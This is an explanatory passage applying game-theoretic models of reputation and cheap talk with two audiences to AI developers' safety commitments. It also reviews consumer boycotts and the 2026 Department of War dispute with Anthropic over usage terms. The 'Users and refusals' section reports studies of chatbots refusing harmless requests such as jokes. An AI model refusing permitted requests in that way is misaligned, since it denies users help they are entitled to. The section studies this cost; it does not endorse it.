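The company spends 0.8 a month on catering to both audiences, and together they pay it no more than they would for plain conduct. The hospitals get full tests on the edition they can see. But they know that any company in this position skips the tests on the start-ups' edition, so they pay 1 when they might have paid 2. The start-ups, in turn, know that the company runs full tests on the hospitals' edition, so they also pay less than they might have.

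A careful company would like to promise the hospitals that it will test both editions. The hospitals have no reason to believe the promise, because if they did, the company could collect their 2 and still skip the tests where only the start-ups were looking. Running those tests wouldn't help the company either, because the start-ups would notice and leave, while the hospitals, who would welcome the change, wouldn't see it.

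So the company would be better off if acting against its nature cost more. If C were 18 or more, both audiences would know that the company couldn't afford to pretend, and it would earn 2 a month without ever paying C. A firm might arrange something like this by choosing staff, or a technical design, that made one of the two courses very hard to follow.

In this model, "worse off" refers to the firm's profit. The audiences pay exactly what they expect to receive, so they break even on average in every pattern. The effect of catering on safety depends on λ. Under plain conduct, a careful company fully tests two editions and a fast one tests none, so the expected number of fully tested editions is 2λ. Under catering, the pressure to please each audience leads both types to fully test one. Catering therefore lowers the expected number from 1.6 to 1 if λ is 0.8, but raises it from 0.4 to 1 if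 λ is 0.2.

### Giving up one audience

A company that can't show everybody everything may do better to stop taking one audience's money. In the example, it would still release both editions but charge only the hospitals. Audiences may find it easier to check who pays a company than how it tests an edition they never use.

If the company knows its own type when it chooses, its choice gives information about that type. A careful company gives up the start-ups, the hospitals conclude that it is careful, and it earns 2 a month instead of 1.2.

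The decision is harder if the company has to commit itself before it knows which type it will turn out to be. Suppose it commits to the hospitals. If it proves to be careful, it will run full tests on both editions at no cost. If it proves to be fast, it will pay 0.8 to test the hospital edition and skip the tests on the start-up edition, which the hospitals can't see. The hospitals therefore pay 1 for the edition they see and λ for the other, and the company expects to earn

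1 + λ − (1 − λ)C.

This is more than the 2 − C it would earn by catering to both if

λ > 1/(1 + C),

which is about 0.56 here. At λ = 0.7, for example, the company expects to earn 1.46 from the hospitals alone. By symmetry, it should keep only the start-ups if λ is below about 0.44. Between the two values, it does better to go on catering to both, wasteful as that is.

The limit would rise from 0.56 to 0.83 if C fell to 0.2, because a company that loses less by catering needs to be surer of its type before it turns paying customers away.

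Business writers often advise firms to focus on one kind of customer, arguing that serving different kinds well takes incompatible processes. Bar-Isaac and Deb give another reason. Even if a firm could serve everyone well, customers who can't check every aspect of its work might rightly suspect that it favours others where they can't see. Bouvard and Levy (2017), in *Horizontal reputation and strategic audience management*, find a similar pattern in a model of leaders who try to influence people with differing biases. Leaders prefer a narrower, more like-minded audience the more their concern for reputation makes them overreact.

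### How the harm differs from the one-audience cases

The honest mechanic and Morris's advisor both have some information about which act is right, and their audiences have to guess whether they used it properly.

The two-masters model has no such private knowledge. The hospitals know what they want and can see whether their own edition provides it. The problem arises because they can't see the other edition, and it would arise even if every audience understood the firm's work perfectly.

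The two causes call for different remedies. A longer public record harmed the mechanic, whereas the company with two editions is harmed by hiding one of them from each audience. Anything that let those audiences see more, such as an audit or a disclosure law, would help the company. Before recommending more openness for a real firm, we therefore need to know whether outsiders misjudge the acts they see or worry about acts they don't see.

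### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The results so far concern equilibria in which the company doesn't randomise and its conduct depends only on what the audiences currently believe. If the company can randomise and the audiences observe it separately, a careful company must always run full tests with some probability where the hospitals are looking, because doing so involves no sacrifice and makes the best impression. From this, Bar-Isaac and Deb show that compromise can still last only for a finite number of periods, and they report that it disappears as firms become very patient. They don't work out every equilibrium with randomising, so less is known about how the other patterns would change.

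Compromise in full view also depends on how audiences react to surprises. In the model, a single unexpected act convinces every audience that the company is one type or the other. If audiences instead treated an unexpected month of full tests as a one-off and went on expecting short ones, a careful company could save 0.6 whenever it liked and lose nothing, so compromise would not hold. The assumption that audiences never reconsider seems to matter less, because Bar-Isaac and Deb say in their 2012 draft that the results are similar if a company has to keep up a pretence to go on being believed.

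The time horizon makes a bigger difference. Suppose everyone knows that the company will close after two months. In the second month, each type acts as it would if reputation didn't matter, so the company will earn 2 whatever its reputation. It therefore has no reason to choose short tests in the first month, and it won't compromise even if every audience sees what it does. The same reasoning works backward from any known final date. Compromise depends on the prospect of more compromise later, so a firm that expects to be sold or wound up on a fixed date is unlikely to compromise.

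Catering, the harmful effect of reputation, can persist in a relationship too short to sustain the helpful effect. With two months, separate observation and λ = 0.5, a careful company that stops catering saves 0.8 now but loses the start-ups' payment of 1 next month, which is worth 0.9 today, so it still caters.

The helpful effect returns if the company needs the support of both audiences, as the manager did when either director could veto a promotion. With the numbers from that example, a reputation of 0.5 earns 1 more in the last month than a reputation of 0 or 1. That difference is worth 0.9 a month earlier, which is more than the 0.6 that short tests cost or the 0.8 that catering costs. The company might therefore choose short tests or even cater in full view, because either would keep its type hidden, and it now gains directly from that.

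Commitment types help when both audiences see everything, but they don't solve the problem when each audience sees only the tests on its own edition. The hospitals can't tell a company that always runs short tests on both editions from one that runs them only on theirs. A careful company that had secured 2.6 by copying the first kind would still be tempted to run full tests for the hospitals and short ones for the start-ups, which could earn it 3.3.

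Bar-Isaac and Deb also considered audiences that sometimes see both acts and sometimes only their own, and found a mixture of the two extreme cases. In the worked case, suppose there is a small chance each month that everybody sees both editions. A careful company could stop catering, lose the start-ups, and earn 1 a month until the hospitals found out and began to pay 2. By the same kind of calculation as above, this is more profitable than catering once the monthly chance exceeds about 1.2%. Plain conduct doesn't automatically follow, because a company that the hospitals fully trusted would still be tempted to fool the start-ups.

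A different model also links compromise to what each side can see. *Damned If You Do and Damned If You Don't* (Dutta, Levine and Modica, 2017) studies two groups that reward or punish a shared member, such as a Catholic Democrat whose church and party want different votes. Each group gets an imperfect signal of whether the member did what it wanted. If the member didn't, the group can't tell whether the member refused to take sides or sided with the other group, and a refusal is worth nothing to it. When both groups compete actively for the member, this middle course never occurs. If they value a compromise more, and have a strong enough signal that the member has made one, they encourage it. A firm that hopes to compromise should therefore also ask whether each audience could recognise a middle course or would mistake it for siding with the other.

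### When customers pay only for what they receive

The most important assumption in applying the model is that each audience pays for both editions. Bar-Isaac and Deb think this is reasonable for shareholders, who have a stake in everything a chief executive does, including when dealing with a trade union. It is less reasonable for consumers, who usually pay for the product they get and don't ask what other customers got.

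If each audience pays only for its own edition, compromise is still impossible under separate observation. But the firm can now cater openly, and doing so can be its best choice. In the worked example, catering would still bring in 1.2 a month. Plain conduct would bring in 1, because only one audience would get what it wanted, and short tests on both editions would also bring in 1 after their cost. The hospitals don't mind what the start-ups get, so the firm has nothing to hide from them, and catering amounts to selling different products to people with different tastes.

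Many real audiences fall in between. Suppose each audience pays up to 1 for its own edition and up to s for the other one, where s is between 0 and 1. Bar-Isaac and Deb don't analyse this case, but the same steps apply. Plain conduct earns 1 + s and catering earns 2 − C, so catering earns less once s is above 1 − C, or 0.2 here. In full view, the company caters only if C ≤ δ(1 − s), which here means s is at most about 0.11. Under separate observation, it caters whenever C ≤ δ, whatever s is. So if customers value the other audience's edition more than a fifth as much as their own, separate observation keeps the company catering even though plain conduct would earn it more.

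Dealing with each audience separately can therefore benefit a firm. In *Horizontal reputation*, by Bouvard and Levy, a firm can make one offer to the whole market or a different offer to each segment. Different offers suit each customer better and bring in more revenue, but adjusting to each customer separately raises the firm's costs. In the equilibrium where the firm moves moderately towards its ideal reputation, it does best with as many separate reputations as possible. In the equilibrium where it overshoots that ideal, it prefers a single reputation for the whole market, because this commits it not to try to please every customer.

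For a firm that sells different terms to different customers, the version in which each customer pays for what it receives is usually the right starting point. An AI developer might offer the public a chatbot with strict usage terms and a defence ministry a model with looser ones. Members of the public who care only about their own chatbot have an s near zero, so the developer can sell both products openly. Applying either version to AI developers is an inference, since neither model is about AI.

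Some of the developer's other audiences are more like the shareholders. An engineer who joined because of the strict terms may object to the loose ones wherever they apply, and so may a hospital chain that worries about being associated with them. If the defence contract is public, these people can see how loose its terms are, and a compromise acceptable to both them and the ministry may be sustainable. If it is secret, they have to guess, and they have little reason to believe a promise that the terms aren't very loose, because the developer would gain by secretly breaking it. They may then ask for higher pay, or offer less for the product, even if they would have accepted the actual terms.

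## Fifth step: work out what can be said or signalled to both audiences at once

A developer with a secret defence contract could tell its engineers privately that the terms aren't very loose, but it would want them to believe that even if they were. A public statement might be more credible because the ministry would hear it too, and a lie that pleased the engineers could hurt the developer's standing with the ministry.

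How much a statement can convey also depends on whether it costs anything to make. A press release about careful testing is cheap talk, like the advice in Morris's game. Paying for an outside audit is a *costly signal*, an act that can reveal a firm's type because it suits one type better than another.

### One speaker and two listeners

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, model a speaker who knows which of two things is true and two listeners who don't. Each listener chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the truth. The speaker's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each listener's action.

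Suppose the company behind the diagnostic assistant has built next year's version with either strict or light safeguards, and customers have to order before they can try it. Hospitals want it only if the safeguards are strict, and start-ups only if they are light. The company would like orders from both. Orders from an audience are worth 10 to the company if the product is what that audience wanted, and 4 if it isn't, because some customers then cancel. The table shows what the company gains by having listeners believe the truth instead of a lie.

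| Safeguards are really | Gain with hospitals | Gain with start-ups | Gain with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | +10 | −4 | +6 |
| Light | −4 | +10 | +6 |

If the company talks only to the hospitals, it will say "strict" even when the safeguards are light, because the truth would lose it an order worth 4. The hospitals know this, so they ignore the claim. The start-ups ignore a private claim of "light" for the same reason. In public the company can make only one claim, and whether the safeguards are strict or light, the true claim earns it 6 more than the false one, so both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. In general, listeners can believe a statement if the relevant column has no negative entries.

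In the table, public statements are credible because each audience's order is worth more when the claim that wins it is true. Opposed audiences alone wouldn't be enough. If the hospitals' order were worth 10 and the start-ups' 4 regardless of the safeguards, the company would always say "strict", and nobody would learn anything from it. For a real firm, we should therefore check whether refunds, cancellations or lost renewals make a misled customer less valuable.

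A second listener can also destroy credibility, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call *subversion*. Suppose an update may have a fault that hospitals can work around if they know about it. The company gains 3 by telling hospitals the truth, whether or not there is a fault, because this avoids accidents and needless precautions, so hospitals can believe a private statement. But the company also gains 8 if investors think there is no fault. Admitting a fault in public would gain it 3 and lose it 8, so it will always say there isn't one, and neither hospitals nor investors will learn anything from its statement.

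If the investors' good opinion were worth only 2, admitting a fault in public would still gain the company 1. The investors could then believe a public statement that they would have to ignore if it were made in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this *one-sided discipline*. Their examples of subversion include letters of recommendation, which may be less honest if the subject will read them, and summit meetings, where negotiating in public may produce only posturing.

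In their model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private will also be honest in public, because the gains from honesty with each listener add together. This result can fail when the speaker has three possible types instead of two. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, finds such cases, where private talk conveys information but no public statement is credible.

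### When the company would rather say nothing

Even if the public would believe the truth, the company may prefer to keep quiet. Suppose customers who don't know how strict the safeguards are would order anyway, because each audience minds missing the right product more than getting the wrong one. The company then gets both orders, worth 14 in total, if it says nothing, but only one order, worth 10, if it tells the truth.

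Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If both will stay as long as they have a fair chance, the boss does better by not telling them. They suggest that such a speaker may refuse to speak in public but be willing to make private statements, which listeners have no reason to believe. An AI developer that reassured the ministry and its engineers separately, but wouldn't describe its terms to both, would fit this pattern. (The model isn't about AI developers, so this is an inference, and a developer might also have ordinary reasons for confidentiality.)

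Silence is harder to maintain if only one audience orders when unsure. If hospitals do and start-ups don't, a company with light safeguards earns 4 by saying nothing and 10 by telling the truth. It can point out publicly that it would have no reason to call its safeguards light if they weren't. Farrell and Gibbons argue that listeners should believe such a statement even if they weren't expecting one.

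### Partial truths, in public and in private

With only two possible states, a speaker who doesn't randomise reveals either everything or nothing. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, let the truth be any number between 0 and 1, which we can think of as how dangerous a new AI model is. Each listener responds with a number, such as a level of precaution, and the speaker wants both responses to match the danger. A listener's *bias* is how far above or below the level of danger they would respond if they knew the truth. The speaker's and listeners' dislike of a response is proportional to the square of its distance from the one they want.

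Suppose all levels of danger are equally likely, and one listener is cautious, with a bias of +½, while the other is relaxed, with a bias of −½. In private, the speaker would understate the danger to the cautious listener and overstate it to the relaxed one. A listener with a bias of ¼ or more in either direction can learn nothing from a private conversation.

In public, however, the speaker tells the exact truth. One audience's response is then 0.5 too high and the other's is 0.5 too low, so the squared distances add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the speaker overstated the danger by 0.1, the responses would be 0.6 too high and 0.4 too low, and the total would rise to 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Understating the danger by 0.1 would give the same total.

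Goltsman and Pavlov show that a public speaker who cares equally about both listeners behaves as if talking to one listener with their average bias, which is zero here. If the speaker cares more about one listener, the average is weighted. Making the cautious listener three times as important would raise it to ¼ and end informative public talk. With equal weights, the average is also ¼ if one listener has no bias and the other has a bias of ½. Private talk is then better, since the speaker can at least tell the unbiased listener everything.

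A speaker can sometimes do better by combining public and private messages. In one of Goltsman and Pavlov's examples, one listener is unbiased and the other has a bias of ¼. The speaker announces publicly whether the danger is above or below about 0.73. The speaker then tells the unbiased listener the exact figure in private, but only if it is above that threshold. The speaker's expected loss is 0.129, compared with 0.135 using only public messages and 0.146 using only private ones.

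Because the announcement is public, the speaker can't tell one listener that the danger is high and the other that it is low. The speaker doesn't always give the unbiased listener the exact figure privately, because the announcement stays honest only if that listener needs it. If the unbiased listener always learned everything privately, the announcement would matter only to the biased listener, who would then have no reason to believe it.

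An AI developer might similarly publish a danger rating and share the technical details only with a government testing body. This application is an inference, and it works only if the testing body wants much the same thing as the developer. In the example, the developer would also have to withhold the details after a low rating, which a regulator might reasonably refuse to accept.

### A laboratory test with two listeners

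Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested Farrell and Gibbons's predictions on 48 Princeton students. The students first played 18 rounds in pairs. In each pair, one student saw the result of a coin toss and sent the message "heads" or "tails", which could be false. The other then chose an action. The students then played 20 rounds in groups of three, where the sender had to give both listeners the same message. Partners and roles changed at random every round.

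Each three-person game combined two of the two-person games, so Battaglini and Makarov could see what the extra listener changed. In the mutual-discipline game, for example, a sender whose listeners believed the message earned 30 for telling the truth and 20 for lying. In the subversion game, such a sender earned 10 for telling the truth and 15 for lying. When lying earns more, the theory predicts that messages will carry no information. Since a coin toss determined what was true, half of the messages would then be true by chance.

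| Game | True messages to listener 1 alone | True messages to listener 2 alone | True messages in public (predicted) | Listener 1 follows public message | Listener 2 follows public message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% | 96% | 100% (100%) | 98% | 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% | 72% | 92% (100%) | 97% | 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% | 63% | 94% (100%) | 95% | 92% |
| Subversion | 97% | 72% | 80% (50%) | 22% | 69% |
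| No communication | 72% | 63% | 56% (50%) | 55% | 70% |

The most striking result came from the mutual-discipline game, where senders told either listener the truth about half the time in private but 94% of the time in public, and both listeners nearly always believed them. Across all five games, Battaglini and Makarov made ten comparisons between what senders did with one listener and with two, and all ten agreed with the theory. In the subversion game, though, 80% of public messages were still true, so the effect was weaker than predicted.

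Listeners had more trouble. In the one-sided-discipline game, listener 2 followed the message only 17% of the time, although 92% of messages were true. Battaglini and Makarov think these listeners considered only their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other listener, whose presence made lying unprofitable. Such mistakes became less common as the students gained experience, and declined fastest in the games where the sender's incentives were hardest for listeners to work out.

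The students could see everyone's payoffs on their screens, but a hospital deciding whether to believe an AI developer would have to guess what the developer earns from the defence ministry. Hospitals could easily make the same mistake as the students, so an honest public commitment may fail to convince the audience that most distrusts the developer.

Listeners may also believe a message and still use it badly. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences* (Li and Peeters, 2016) reports an experiment in which an established firm had a reason to understate demand to two potential competitors. The firm's messages contained more truth than the theory predicts, and the competitors detected it. But they didn't make better decisions about entering the market than they could have made without any messages.

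### When the message costs money

Farrell and Gibbons also discuss a message that costs money to send. During the inflation of the 1970s, American firms could lower their reported profits, and therefore their taxes, by using the most recent costs to value the goods they sold. Many were slow to switch to this method. One explanation is that investors saw the same profit figures as the tax authority, and firms were willing to pay more tax to look profitable to them.

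Borrowing can also signal to two audiences at once. *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) analyses a firm whose financing is visible both to the capital market and to another uninformed party, such as a competitor. As *Signaling with Capital Structure Revisited* (Wanzenried, 2002) describes it, the firm knows how strong demand is and issues debt. It then competes with a rival that has seen the debt but doesn't know the level of demand. The firm might want lenders to know that demand is strong so that they offer better terms, but this news could also encourage the rival to expand.

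Suppose the firm needs to raise 17, and demand is equally likely to be high or low. This table, with invented amounts, shows its profit before it pays its financiers.

| Demand | Rival knows demand | Rival doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 112 |
| Low | 60 | 58 |
| Average | 80 | 85 |

If high-demand and low-demand firms raise money in the same way, investors value both at the average of 85 and want a 20% stake in return for the 17. A high-demand firm then keeps 89.6 and a low-demand firm keeps 46.4. If their financing revealed the level of demand, they would keep 83 and 43. Both types therefore prefer to look alike, and nobody learns the level of demand from their financing.

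If the figures in the last column fall to 101 and 55, their average is 78, and investors who don't know the firm's type would want about 22% of it. That would leave a high-demand firm with only 79. It does better to borrow the 17 and let everybody learn that demand is high, which leaves it with 83. A low-demand firm won't copy it, because a rival that believed demand was high would expand, leaving the low-demand firm with less than 38. The low-demand firm sells shares to raise the money instead and keeps 43.

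Whether the firm pools or separates depends on whether its average profit before financing costs is higher when the rival can't tell if demand is high or low. Gertner and colleagues find that the reasonable equilibria, those that don't rest on implausible beliefs, maximise this average. Competing investors break even on average, so if they undervalue high-demand firms, they overvalue low-demand ones by the same amount. The rival's response, by contrast, changes the firm's average profit.

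We can apply the same reasoning to a developer considering an outside safety audit, although this too is an inference. In the first step's concave example, with a reputation of 0.4, even a careful developer earns more while audiences are unsure, so neither type wants an audit that would reveal the truth. In the convex example, both types earn more if audiences learn the truth.

*Capital structure with countervailing incentives* (Spiegel and Spulber, 1997) models a regulated utility that wants investors to think its costs are low and the regulator to think they are high. The first belief raises its market value, and the second lets it charge more. If the utility has a large investment to finance, high-cost and low-cost firms choose the same mix of debt and equity, because a firm that revealed its costs would lose more from one audience's reaction than it gained from the other's. With small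 or medium-sized investments, the two types may choose differently and so reveal their costs, with high-cost firms issuing more shares and low-cost firms relying more on debt.

Spiegel and Spulber suggest that pooling could explain why a well-known study of American electric utilities in the 1950s found no sizeable link between their debt and their market value. The finding is weak evidence for pooling, because there could be other explanations for it.

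### "Acting white"

The two audiences may also care about different traits, so that one act signals something different to each. David Austen-Smith and Roland Fryer used this idea in 2005 to explain "acting white", an accusation that some Black American students face from their peers for doing well at school. Employers take education as a sign of ability, but the peer group wants loyal members and may take the same education as a sign that a student will leave.

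Suppose the group accepts only students who stop at ordinary grades, and acceptance is worth 8 to each of them. After allowing for effort, further study would be worth 2 to one student, 6 to another and 15 to a third. The third student studies and loses the group's acceptance. The other two stop at the same level, so employers can't tell them apart, although further study would have been worth three times as much to one as to the other. This can happen even if the group has nothing against education itself.

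### Firms that understate good conduct

A company that has already done the safety tests may have a similar reason to keep quiet about them. Suppose publishing the results would gain it 3 from hospitals but lose it 5 from investors, who would take them as a sign that the managers don't watch costs. The company will keep the results to itself, and anyone who judges it by its public commitments will underrate its conduct. But it also can't earn anything from hospitals by testing, so it may eventually stop unless it has some other reason to test.

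A company's silence about its good conduct doesn't by itself show that it fears an opposed audience. It might keep quiet about an environmental target because environmental groups, which support the target, would attack the company for missing it. It would be stronger evidence of opposed audiences if companies shared their targets privately with sympathetic customers, or went quiet when investors hostile to environmental spending gained influence.

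### What a developer's safety commitment can convey

A developer's public promise to keep its safeguards strict is cheap talk if the developer can drop it without penalty, and a costly signal if the developer has to pay for audits or give up contracts. The table applies each model to a developer with one audience that wants strict safeguards and another that wants loose ones. These applications are inferences. Private assurances in the table are those the other audience never hears about.

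| Model | Public commitment | Private assurance to each audience |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell and Gibbons, when the truth pays overall | Both audiences can believe it | Neither can believe it if the developer would tell each what it wants to hear |
| Farrell and Gibbons, when one audience's reaction makes a lie pay | Conveys nothing | Credible only to an audience with which honesty pays |
| Goltsman and Pavlov | More precise the closer the audiences' average wishes are to the developer's | More precise the closer that audience's wishes are to the developer's |
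| Gertner and colleagues | A costly commitment reveals nothing about the developer's type if it earns more on average by keeping an audience guessing | A costly act can inform one audience without provoking the other |
| Austen-Smith and Fryer | A strong commitment singles out developers willing to lose an audience, while others look alike | Costly proof of care can win one audience without losing the other |

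## Sixth step: measure what each audience of an AI developer rewards

Whether a developer gains from a strong safety commitment depends on how much each audience would reward it, and the amounts used so far are invented. Real amounts are hard to measure because people who say they will leave a company often stay. Researchers have measured what buyers actually did in three disputes that divided American consumers by party. None involved AI, but the studies show how such measurements work and where they can mislead.

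### Three brands that divided their customers

In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a large Latin food brand, praised President Trump. Critics called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters organised a "buycott", buying Goya's products to show support. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) used records of consumers' purchases to find the net effect. The boycott dominated social media and news coverage, yet sales rose by 22% overall, according to INFORMS's *Political controversy triggered by Goya CEO’s Political Statements in 2020 Sheds Light*, and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties.

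The rise in Goya's sales was over within three weeks. First-time buyers had made up 16.9% of sales, according to Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023), but the new customers from Republican areas didn't keep buying. SciTechDaily reported that a modest boycott effect lasted up to eight weeks in heavily Democratic counties. Latino consumers, who are Goya's core customers and tend to vote Democratic, didn't significantly cut their purchases.

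Bud Light's losses were larger and lasted longer. In April 2023 the beer brand worked with a transgender influencer on a social media post, which led to a boycott. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) found that sales fell by 28% over the next three months, and by more in mostly Republican counties than in mostly Democratic ones. The boycott cost the brewer over $1 billion in revenue in 2023, according to the trade magazine Brauwelt.

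No buycott offset this. Some LGBTQ advocates thought the company's first response was too conciliatory towards the boycotters, and experts told ABC News that the boycott grew as people on the left became frustrated too. In Dutta, Levine and Modica's model, a member caught between two groups faces a similar risk, since each group may mistake a middle course for siding with the other.

The third case is Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter in October 2022 and later campaigned for Trump. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compares monthly car registrations in counties with different shares of Democratic voters. Tesla's sales had been growing faster in Democratic counties before Musk bought Twitter, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. The paper instead projects the earlier trend forward and, separately,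 compares Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties.

The two methods gave similar results. Without Musk's partisan activities, Tesla would have sold 1 million to 1.26 million more cars in the United States by April 2025, or 67% to 83% more than it did. The effect grew over time, and by the first quarter of 2025 monthly sales would have been about 150% higher. Musk's activities also raised other makers' sales of electric and hybrid cars by 17% to 22%.

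These comparisons measure the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' reactions, so the total loss also depends on whether Republicans bought more. Gillingham and colleagues cite a survey in which support for Tesla fell among Democrats without rising among Republicans. Yet the share of Republicans with a positive view of Musk rose from 30% to 75% between August 2021 and March 2025, according to NBC polls, so many people evidently came to like him without wanting a Tesla.

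### Does punishment outlast reward?

In all three cases it did. Goya's reward was the larger effect while it lasted, but a 1.3% fall over a year would have cancelled it, even if the 22% rise had continued for the full three weeks. Bud Light and Tesla had lasting losses and no sign of a matching gain.

A likely reason is that Goya's new supporters had little use for its products, so they stopped buying once they had made their point. People who gave up Bud Light or decided against a Tesla had been customers, or likely ones, and could easily buy another beer or electric car. The loss was small at Goya, where the core customers stayed. A firm should therefore give more weight to the reactions of people who already need what it sells, and check how easily they could switch.

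Three famous cases can't establish a general rule, because researchers tend to study the boycotts that attract attention. The organisational scholar Gerald Davis told ABC News that most boycotts have very little effect. In Penn Today's *Bud Light boycott still hammers local distributors one year later*, Maurice Schweitzer of the Wharton School calls the Bud Light boycott an exception to decades of largely ineffective ones. All three disputes were also about politics, not product safety. An AI developer's safeguards change the product, so a customer may dislike them without having any political view of the company.

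### Users and refusals

Users meet refusals more often than any other safeguard. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people enter a request, see answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The classifier distinguished between ethical refusals, technical refusals (for example, because the model has no access to live prices) and disclaimers, in which a model states a concern but still attempts the task.

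| Type of answer | Wins overall | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Users were more tolerant of refusals when the request was plainly harmful. For requests that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as illicit, ethical refusals won 15% of the time, lost 34%, and tied the rest. But the tool flagged only 30% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds. The others included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Longer refusals also did better, perhaps because they gave reasons or suggested alternatives. So part of the penalty is for refusing harmless requests or refusing curtly, and a developer could avoid that part without helping anyone do harm.

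Users give up nothing by voting, so votes don't show whether refusals drive them away. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer by studying whether people continued a conversation. People who make risky requests may be more likely to leave anyway, so Kireyev used the randomness in chatbots' answers. The same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes grant an almost identical one. He compared what users did next in each case, using two large collections of real conversations.

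Thirteen samples, each pairing one model with one pool of conversations, were large enough for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. Kireyev's adjustment, which compared similar requests, made a big difference for some models. Koala-13b users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal before the adjustment, but only 3 points less likely after it, and that remaining difference could have been chance.

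The effect also depended on who was using the model. The drop after a refusal by GPT-4o was 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and 2.9 points in a sample with more risky requests. In a sample of risky conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, users seemed, if anything, more likely to continue after a refusal, but 78% of their non-empty follow-up messages repeated or escalated the refused request. Users who continue a conversation are therefore not always satisfied.

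We can't put these percentages straight into the first step's sum, which needs profits. A large effect per refusal can also be small overall. Ethical refusals were 2.7% of all answers in Pasch's data, so if each one lowered continuation by 10 points, the average across all conversations would fall by about 0.27 points. The drop could be much larger for an app whose users make risky requests all the time, such as a role-play app. Kireyev measured a user's next message, not subscriptions, and he warns that both platforms attract enthusiasts and testers. The models he studied are also older than those now on sale.

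*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) estimates how refusals affect competition, again using votes between pairs of models. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones, but they gave better answers and had larger market shares. Their strictness let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests, so a rule that made every model refuse the same things could increase the proprietary models' share. By this estimate, strict developers lose some business from risky requests to laxer rivals, but a better product can make up for the loss.

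### What people say and what they choose

Pasch notes that people generally support safeguards against harmful content in principle. On Chatbot Arena, though, an ethical refusal almost never beat a normal answer. These preferences can be consistent, since someone can want chatbots to refuse to help criminals and still be annoyed when one refuses to write a joke. Arena users judged answers to their own requests, so their votes don't measure any value they place on a model refusing somebody else.

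Survey answers may also depend on what people have just experienced. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), about 480 people used chatbots that responded to requests in different ways. They reacted most negatively to direct refusals, and partial help was the least unpopular alternative to full compliance. They also said what chatbots ought to do. The chatbot's response explained about 22% of the variation in these ethical judgments, while the user's intent explained almost none. If what a chatbot does changes people's views of what it should do, a developer can't treat a survey as a fixed measure of demand for safeguards.

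A better measure would be to offer two versions of the same model at different prices, one stricter than the other. But this could show what people would pay to have other users refused only if the stricter version were stricter for everybody.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

Government buyers are fewer and larger, and one of them publicly reacted to a developer's safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. The following account comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out largely undisputed facts.

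The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. The agreement's usage terms were looser than those for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited some uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these bans and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do.

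In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Both sides then argued in public while still exchanging draft terms in private.

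On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise the department would label the company a "supply-chain risk", a legal category meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

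The next afternoon, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation is dated 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the department's negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

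Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, under different statutes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records the case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Blocked both directives and the label for the time being |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the label under the other statute |
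| 27 August | California district court | Found unlawful retaliation for speech, a denial of due process and a misuse of the statute |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation, by two judges to one |

In April the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in how the department obtains AI during a war. In September it held that Hegseth had stayed within his authority. The California court said the department was free to choose another supplier but couldn't use an accusation of sabotage to punish a critic.

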